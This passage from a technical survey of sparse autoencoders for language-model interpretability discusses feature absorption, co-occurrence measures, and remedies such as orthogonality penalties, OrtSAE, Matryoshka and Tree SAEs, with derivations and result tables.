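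Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, using noun families from the lexical database WordNet. They estimated each family's threshold from its activations and measured how much better the autoencoders' atoms matched the parent direction than the children's directions. A higher threshold should make it harder to drop the children, so the theory predicts a negative correlation between the threshold and this difference.

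After choosing their measures on 50 families, they applied the procedure unchanged to new ones. Controlling for family size, the correlation was −0.605 over 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 over 41 families at layer 11. When they replaced the true children with children from other families, none of 500 random assignments gave a correlation as strong.

These correlations are strong, but they don't establish the threshold in a language model. The SAEs limit the number of active latents and have no λ, and the test compares families without varying sparsity. For a fixed family size, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the children's activations differ. A dictionary's atoms might follow that difference because of the shape of the data, even if no threshold were involved. The random assignments rule out arbitrary groupings as an explanation, but they don't match the families on word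 frequency or lexical similarity.

The two layers also required different measures of the parent direction. At layer 6 it was the family's average. The average didn't pass the random-assignment test at layer 11, so there the researchers used the direction in which the family's activations varied most. Before developing these measures, they had preregistered one based on whether a family's words shared the same most active latent. It required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they found +0.41, which they traced largely to family size.

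Adding the recovered parent direction to the model's activations raised the logit margin for the parent category by a median of 0.052, while adding random directions had almost no effect. But adding the recovered child direction had the same effect. The model responds to something the family shares, and the experiment doesn't show that the SAE's parent atom isolates it.

### How often latents fire together

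Since co-occurrence causes the trouble, it seems natural to measure it directly. Levinson does so for an SAE with 20,480 latents, about 64 of them active per token, trained on GPT-2 large. The measure is the phi coefficient φ, which is the ordinary correlation between two latents when each token counts only as "fires" or "does not fire":

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the firing rates and p₁₂ is the rate at which both fire. Over about 209 million pairs and 35 million tokens, the average absolute value was 0.00227.

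The reported average of 0.00227 is hard to interpret because it also counts pairs of latents that fire together less often than chance. If every latent fired equally often, each would fire on about 0.3 percent of tokens, and two that never fired together would have a φ of −0.0031, which is larger in magnitude than the average. Most of the average could therefore come from latents that rarely or never fire together.

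Absorption also reduces the average |φ|. With the frequencies of the four-feature toy model, separate latents for the parent and child have a φ of 0.40. In the absorbed dictionary, the two latents never fire together, and φ is −0.11. A lower average |φ| can therefore mean that a dictionary has fewer blended latents or more absorption.

Levinson trained four more SAEs of the same kind and reports an average of 0.00215, varying by about 0.00001 between runs. The first SAE was 0.00012 above that average, which is twelve times the variation. Either separate runs differ more than those four did, or something else in the comparison changed. This matters when evaluating claims that a training method reduces the measure by a few percent.

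A common rule for finding parent-child pairs treats one latent as another's parent if it fires almost every time the other does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this rule also pairs unrelated latents. One latent with no recognisable meaning fired on 20 percent of tokens, and the rule made it the parent of most of the interpretable latents. The rule also made a latent for times and days the parent of one for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the first happened to fire weakly on those words.

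Both examples come from an architecture that ties each child's firing to an assigned parent, but Cao and colleagues also report unrelated pairs in other SAEs. They propose an additional test that requires both atoms to point towards a probe for the child's concept.

The co-firing rule also misses pairs with complete absorption, because their latents never fire together. These pairs matter most here. The original first-letter test avoids this problem because its probe doesn't depend on the parent's latent.

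### Two accounts of the same activations

The first-letter experiments do not determine which features the model has. It might represent "short" with two features, one for the word and one for the letter S, or with a single feature whose direction partly overlaps with the direction for other S words. The activations could be identical in both cases. The probe would then find the letter in either case, and removing latent 1085, or just its S component, would change the model's answer in the same way in either case. Olah's pair code raised the same difficulty.

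Latent 6510 has lost part of its feature on the first account, while the dictionary may describe the model correctly on the second. Either way, the latent misses "short", which is what matters to someone who wants to detect words that start with S. Researchers can establish this kind of failure for any concept they can label, without knowing the true features. They can also vary the SAE's width and L0 to show that these settings affect how often it happens.

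Results from spelling are harder to generalise to other concepts. Thousands of words are strictly nested under 26 letters, so spelling may produce more absorption than a concept whose specific cases sometimes occur without the general one. Other concepts can also be hard to label. Deception, for example, which a model might be monitored for, has disputed boundaries and few reliable labels. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends the benchmark to families of concepts, which should make its scores less dependent on spelling, but researchers still have to choose and label each family.

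Deciding between the two accounts of "short" would require inputs on which the S direction and the rest of the word's representation vary separately. Experimenters could then check whether latent 6510 supplied the difference, as the parent's latent did under partial absorption in the synthetic experiments.

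## Trials of penalties and architectures meant to recover atomic features

The usual losses often reward composed latents, so a remedy has to change what training rewards. Most proposals add a term to the loss or restrict the codes the SAE can produce. Each favors separate features only if some assumption holds, for instance that feature directions are perpendicular, or that general features explain more of the data than specific ones.

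### Charging for overlap between atoms

In absorption, the child's atom points partly along its parent, so we could penalize the overlap. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026), for example, adds the squared dot product of every pair of atoms, weighted by μ, to the loss of a TopK autoencoder. If the atoms have unit length, each pair adds μcos² to the loss, where cos is the pair's cosine similarity.

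For a nested pair of perpendicular features, let δ again be the angle by which the child's atom tilts towards the parent. The cosine of the two atoms is sin δ, so the penalty is about μδ². The tilt saves about λδ of L1 penalty on each joint sample. The total change,

−λδ · P(both) + μδ²,

is smallest at

δ ≈ λ · P(both) / (2μ).

This has the same form as the earlier result for a child that sometimes fires alone. A penalty of strength μ holds the atom in place as strongly as if the child fired alone on a fraction 2μ of all samples. The exact formula for larger tilts also applies, with 2μ in place of P(B alone). The table uses λ = 0.01 and a child that fires with its parent on 5 percent of samples.

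| μ | Tilt at the minimum | Parent's latent when both fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4° | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 12° | 0.78 |
| 0.0005 | 23° | 0.58 |
| 0.0002 | 45° | 0 |

Absorption is complete when μ is below about 0.59 · λ · P(both). Since μ is the same for every pair and this threshold rises with P(both), the penalty works worst on the pairs that occur together most often.

A penalty on squared cosines also works badly when the child is much stronger than the parent. A child k times as strong as the parent makes the pull on the child's atom k times as large, and the parent's latent turns off at a smaller tilt. For k = 5, roughly the ratio suggested by the latent for "short" in Gemma 2 2B, preventing complete absorption takes a penalty about 19 times as strong as for k = 1. The penalty on the fully absorbed atom is small because the atom's cosine with the parent is only 0.20.

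A strong penalty makes the child's atom perpendicular to the parent's, whether or not the features are. Suppose the true directions have a cosine of 0.3. The child's atom is then about 17 degrees away from its true direction, B, and the parent's latent is 1.3 on joint samples because it also encodes the part of B that lies along the parent's direction. Reconstruction is still exact and both latents fire on the right samples, so the error matters little for detecting the features, but a user who adds or removes the child's feature with this atom will be using the wrong direction.

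A language model with more features than dimensions can't make them all perpendicular, but it can come close. For 65,536 atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, even the most evenly spread dictionary has an average squared cosine only 3.5 percent below that of random directions. The penalty therefore acts mainly on atoms whose directions are unusually similar. Whether it should separate them depends on whether the model's own features share a direction, as "apple" and "banana" may share "fruit".

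### The failure on colours and shapes

Till had suggested a penalty of this kind, using the absolute values of the cosines, in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues tried two versions on their data with two colours and two shapes. One averaged the signed cosines over all pairs of atoms and the other averaged the absolute values, but neither helped.

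The four true directions in that experiment form two opposite pairs at right angles to each other. The composed directions are the same four rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the directions together doesn't change the angles between them, so any penalty on these angles is the same for both sets.

The signed version is weaker still. The cosines of four unit atoms can't sum to less than −2, and any two opposite pairs reach that minimum, whatever the angle between the pairs. The absolute version had a new problem, as some atoms collapsed onto each other. Identical atoms and opposite atoms both have an absolute cosine of 1, so this version penalizes a useful opposite pair as much as a useless duplicate. Anders and colleagues worked out why a duplicate then stays where it is. When it is aligned with one atom and perpendicular to two others, its absolute cosines sum to 1, but the sum rises to 2.12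 at 45 degrees, halfway to a more useful position.

More dimensions remove part of the difficulty. If all five colours and three shapes from Olah's example have perpendicular directions, the atoms for "red circle" and "red square" have a cosine of 0.5, and the penalty favors separate colours and shapes over pairs. But when the features have fixed strengths, the penalty doesn't uniquely determine the atoms. Every sample contains as much colour as shape, so the samples all lie in a seven-dimensional subspace. Reflecting the eight atoms across this subspace leaves every sample, every code and every angle between atoms unchanged, but the reflected atom for "red" has a cosine of only 0.75 with the true one.

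### OrtSAE

The best-documented orthogonality penalty for language models comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*. For each atom they take the largest cosine with any other atom, square it, and average over the dictionary:

γ · (1/n) · Σᵢ (maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))².

Comparing all pairs of atoms would be slow, so at each training step they divide the latents at random into groups of 8,192 and compare atoms only within a group. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of latents. Because the penalty uses signed cosines, it is zero for opposite atoms and largest for duplicates. It would therefore avoid the collapse that Anders and colleagues saw, but it could not favor their true directions over the composed ones either.

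Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, they report 65 percent less absorption and 15 percent less composition than in traditional SAEs. They also trained SAEs on layer 20 of two models and published these results in full.

| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Absorption | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.490 |
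| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.349 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.323 |

Compared with BatchTopK, OrtSAE reduces absorption by 57 percent on Gemma and 53 percent on Llama, and composition by about 31 percent on both. The 65 percent reduction in absorption may be slightly high. The paper reports that absorption drops by 0.17 on layer 12, which would leave OrtSAE at about 0.09, but its test of different group sizes at the same L0 gives values from 0.15 to 0.20. With those values, a drop of 0.17 is a reduction of about half.

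The composition score is weaker evidence than the absorption score. It measures how much of the atoms' variance a meta-SAE can explain with four meta-latents per atom. Perpendicular atoms share little structure, so the penalty lowers this score almost by construction, and a dictionary of random directions would score very well. The claim that OrtSAE finds 9 percent more distinct features has the same weakness. An atom counted as distinct if no atom in the other dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.2 with it, and nearly any random direction would meet that criterion in a space this large.

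Absorption depends on which latents fire on which words, so the penalty doesn't automatically lower it. Some absorption remains, possibly because the penalty counts only each atom's nearest neighbour. In OrtSAE on layer 20 of Gemma, the average cosine with that neighbour was 0.11. The atom for "short" in the first-letter study had a cosine of 0.12 with the letter probe, so an overlap large enough to stop a letter latent from firing may be typical under this penalty.

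OrtSAE explained only 0.7 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK in both layer-20 tests. Computing the penalty every fifth step, with five times the weight, removed most of the extra computation and kept the results within 1 to 2 percent of the original.

### Constraints on the encoder

Tying the weights, so that each latent's encoder row equals its atom, rules out absorption. With the atoms A and (A + B)/√2, the parent's latent would receive an input of 1 on "short", the same as on any other S word, so no threshold could turn it off for "short" alone.

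Tied weights are really a strict form of orthogonality. If several tied latents fire together over a range of strengths, they reconstruct the data exactly only when their atoms are perpendicular. For the nested pair, this leaves one other possibility: both atoms can turn together, away from A and B, to

cos θ · A − sin θ · B and sin θ · A + cos θ · B.

Without biases, reconstruction stays exact up to a rotation of 45 degrees. The L1 penalty is cos θ + sin θ when the parent fires alone and 2 cos θ when both features fire. At 45 degrees both equal √2, so the rotated dictionary has a lower average penalty than the atomic one if the child is present in more than about 41 percent of the parent's firings. This rotated dictionary contains the composed direction A + B and the direction A − B. At angles between 0 and 45 degrees, the average penalty is higher than at whichever of the two endpoints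 has the lower one. The atomic dictionary is a local minimum as long as the parent sometimes fires alone.

In the four-feature experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the child feature fired 20 percent of the times the parent did, and tied SAEs recovered all four features. Their tied SAE also recovered ten features packed into nine dimensions, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero. Some error was unavoidable because ten directions can't all be perpendicular in nine dimensions. The error would presumably be larger in a language model.

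*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with a related penalty, which pushes the encoder row of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the atoms of the others. This penalty doesn't distinguish an atomic dictionary from an absorbed one, because the absorbed pair already satisfies the condition. The parent's encoder row, A − B, is perpendicular to the child's atom, (A + B)/√2, and the child's row, √2·B, is perpendicular to the parent's atom, A. The same holds for every dictionary that passed the cone test earlier, if its encoder is the exact inverse of its decoder. The penalty can still discourage duplicates, and in practice it greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

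*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE that uses matching pursuit instead of a single encoder pass. The SAE picks the atom closest to the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. Because each remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, the atoms for a parent feature and its child can become perpendicular without every pair in the dictionary having to be perpendicular.

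However, this procedure does not prevent absorption. On the input A + B, an absorbed dictionary contains the atom (A + B)/√2, which reconstructs the input exactly, so the search ends after one step instead of the two needed with separate atoms. In a comparison on GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that this design reconstructed activations better than any other SAE they tested, but did significantly worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder on absorption and splitting.

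### Nested dictionaries

A different approach makes the general latents useful on their own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and choose several cutoffs. The first m latents must reconstruct the input without help from the rest, for each cutoff m, and the loss adds up the errors:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖².

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The assumption is that general features explain more of the data than specific ones and so come early in the ordering.

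In the nested pair, the inner level contains the parent's latent and the outer level adds the child's. On a joint sample, the inner level has a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, because the inner level then reconstructs nothing. Nested training therefore penalizes absorption in a way that ordinary training doesn't.

The inner level also creates a problem. It has no latent for the child, so it is a narrow SAE of the kind that hedges, and Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. The two-feature case shows how the trade works. Give the inner level's loss, including its L1 penalty, a weight w relative to the outer level's. The child's atom keeps a tilt of about

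λ(1 + 1/w)

towards the parent, which no longer depends on how often the two fire together. Ignoring sparsity and biases, the parent's atom tilts towards the child by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2w/(1 + w) · P(both) / P(A alone).

The table gives both effects, calculated separately, for λ = 0.01. The parent fires alone on 20 percent of samples and together with the child on another 5 percent.

| Inner weight w | Child's share in the parent's atom, relative to A | Parent's latent when both fire |
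|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.46 |

As w grows without limit, the child's share approaches 0.236, the value for an SAE with a single latent and no bias. Lower weights reduce hedging but bring back absorption. Chanin and colleagues likewise found that adjusting the level weights could improve Matryoshka SAEs, though both problems remained.

With five equally weighted levels and the parent in the innermost one, the child's share is 0.05 if the child's latent is in the second level and 0.19 if it is in the last. Hedging is therefore worst for children whose latents are in late levels.

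Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data with 20 features in a tree, where a child could fire only with its parent. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features, but its atoms also contained small components of other features, as some hedging would produce. The comparison isn't quite clean, because only the Matryoshka SAE had its sparsity penalty adjusted to target the true average number of active features, which is unknown for a language model.

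The group also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on words for girls and women, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the general latent and the one for "Lily".

Matryoshka SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and cutoffs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full width. At an L0 of 40, their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 percent longer to train. A different group's OrtSAE experiments also found the lowest absorption in Matryoshka SAEs.

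First-letter features may be an easy case for this method. They apply to a large part of the vocabulary, so their latents probably end up in the innermost level, while latents for single words come later. Fixed cutoffs do not help when parent and child fall between the same two cutoffs, since every reconstruction then includes both latents or neither. Drawing the cutoffs at random for each batch, as in the synthetic test, would eventually separate any two latents. Bussmann and colleagues preferred fixed cutoffs for Gemma because these scored slightly better.

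Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained it and an unextended copy on another 250 million tokens. They measured how much of the difference between the two SAEs' original atoms lay along the new atoms, beyond what random directions would give. Hedging was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below, and it did not reach zero in any SAE, even at a width of 65,536. The innermost Matryoshka level has 2,048 latents, which is within the range where hedging was severe.

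Nesting also does not determine which general latents the SAE learns. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that separate training runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, may produce different ones.

### Penalizing atoms that decompose

Since meta-SAEs can break down the atoms of a finished dictionary, one could use them to discourage such atoms during training. Levinson trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main one. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild each atom dᵢ from a few shared directions, giving an approximation d̂ᵢ, and the main SAE pays

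λ₂ · (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²).

An atom contributes 1 to the sum if the meta-SAE rebuilds it perfectly, and less if the meta-SAE can't rebuild it. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE. The method assumes that a composed atom is easier to rebuild from shared directions than an atomic one.

For two atoms, this acts as an orthogonality penalty. Suppose the meta-SAE has a single latent. The atoms of the absorbed pair are 45 degrees apart, so a direction halfway between them leaves a squared error of only 0.15 for each. For two perpendicular atoms, the average error can't be lower than 0.5. In a larger dictionary, the penalty can also apply to an atom that combines several others without being very close to any of them, which a penalty on pairs of atoms might miss. But it also penalizes true features that share directions.

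Levinson tested nine settings on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. Compared with an SAE trained alone, the best setting (λ₂ = 0.3, σ² = 1) lowered the average |φ|, the measure of how strongly latents co-occur, by 7.5 percent but raised squared reconstruction error by 9.3 percent. Replacing the model's activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 3.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the SAE trained alone.

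The fall in co-occurrence is less impressive when compared with the four control SAEs described earlier. The jointly trained SAE had an average |φ| of about 0.00210, only about 2 percent below the controls' average.

Another control kept the meta-SAE but set the penalty to zero. This produced no systematic change, which suggests that the penalty, not the joint training, causes the effect. Levinson also writes that the effect grows steadily with λ₂, but the results contradict this, since average |φ| at λ₂ = 1 was 2.6 to 3.8 percent higher than the baseline. Absorption also lowers average |φ|, so a lower value can't establish that the latents are atomic.

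In a separate test of interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent, then tried to use it to tell real examples of the latent's activity from altered ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248. The jointly trained SAE scored higher on 51.6 percent of the matched latents, so the improvement is real but small. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the score by 8.6 percent, though the SAEs had not fully converged and co-occurrence barely changed.

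It isn't clear that these latents are more atomic in the sense used here. In Levinson's main example, two latents replace a single latent for the word "too", one for "too" meaning "excessively" and one for "too" meaning "also". Separating the meanings is useful if the model represents them separately. But each new latent is for a word in a particular kind of context, and Till suspected that latents of this kind were composed. Levinson argues that specialisation alone wouldn't replace one latent with several distinct ones, but ordinary feature splitting does that.

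### Trees of latents

If features form a hierarchy, an SAE can build the hierarchy into its code, so that using a child feature normally means using its parent too. The idea is older than SAEs, and Jenatton and colleagues developed tree-structured sparsity for sparse coding in 2010.

One penalty with this effect groups each latent with all its descendants and sums the largest activation from each group. For the nested pair, the parent's group contains both latents and the child's group contains only the child. On a joint sample, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the atomic code, (1, 1), and √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83 for the absorbed code, (0, √2), because the child's activation also counts towards the parent's group. A partial tilt gives a penalty of 2/cos δ, which is lowest at zero tilt, so this penalty selects the atomic dictionary when the features have equal strengths.

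If the penalty on each group is its Euclidean length instead of its largest activation, the minimum has a tilt of about 17 degrees, and the parent's latent has an activation of 0.69 on joint samples. Both versions of the penalty require specifying which latent is the parent of which.

The Tree SAE, by Cao and colleagues, learns these assignments during training. It arranges the latents in layers and allows a latent to fire only if its assigned parent in a lower layer does. Absorption then doesn't reduce the number of active latents, since the parent has to fire anyway. This rule alone would still allow the parent to fire very weakly, but the loss also requires each set of layers to reconstruct the input without the layers above it, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

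Some latents end up under a parent that rarely fires, and so never learn anything. Training periodically moves these dead latents to parents that are often active or reconstruct their inputs badly.

The additional test that Cao and colleagues propose for parent-child pairs, which they call the reconstruction condition, gives each pair the score

min(p · d_child, p · d_parent),

where p is the probe direction for the child's concept. This removes unrelated pairs, but it doesn't distinguish absorbed pairs from atomic ones. If p points along A + B, the score is 0.71 in both cases. And if A and B are perpendicular, a good probe for the child may need only B, so a correct atomic pair could score zero.

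The comparison on GPT-2 small used SAEs with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both were much better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs were slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs on composition, but reconstructed activations better than both other types. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and composition, and with 49,000 the two performed about equally well.

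Tree SAEs also contained many more pairs that satisfied both the firing rule and the reconstruction condition. This mainly confirms that the design works as intended, since their architecture enforces the first and their loss encourages the second. Some assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition. The design also produces many dead latents, which the reassignments reduce but don't eliminate.

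A tree is also limited because each latent can have only one parent. The word "short" starts with S, but it is also an adjective and a word about size. If the latent for "short" belongs under "starts with S", the gate doesn't help keep the adjective latent active. Nested levels can protect several parents at once if they all come before the child.

### What each criterion selects

The table compares these criteria with the earlier ones on the nested pair. A and B are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength one whenever it fires. The parent fires on 25 percent of samples, and the child joins it on 5 percent. Smaller is better for L0, L1, volume, entropy, the squared cosine and the error left by the parent's latent alone.

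The last column covers exact dictionaries for features whose strengths vary continuously, with the child at most ρ times as strong as the parent. Entropy here depends only on whether a latent fires. A description-length criterion would add the bits needed to store the dictionary, but both dictionaries have two atoms, so this wouldn't distinguish them.

| Criterion | Atomic | Absorbed | Selects at fixed strengths | Selects at varying strengths |
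|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, average | 0.30 | 0.25 | Absorbed | No preference |
| L1, average | 0.30 | 0.271 | Absorbed | Child's atom along A + ρB |
| Volume, relative to atomic | 1 | 0.8 | Absorbed | Child's atom along A + ρB |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.098 | 1.008 | Absorbed | No preference |
| Orthogonality, cos² of the two atoms | 0 | 0.5 | Atomic | Atomic, but only because A and B are perpendicular |
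| Nesting, average squared error of the parent's latent alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | Close to atomic, with some of B in the parent's atom | Close to atomic, with some of B in the parent's atom |
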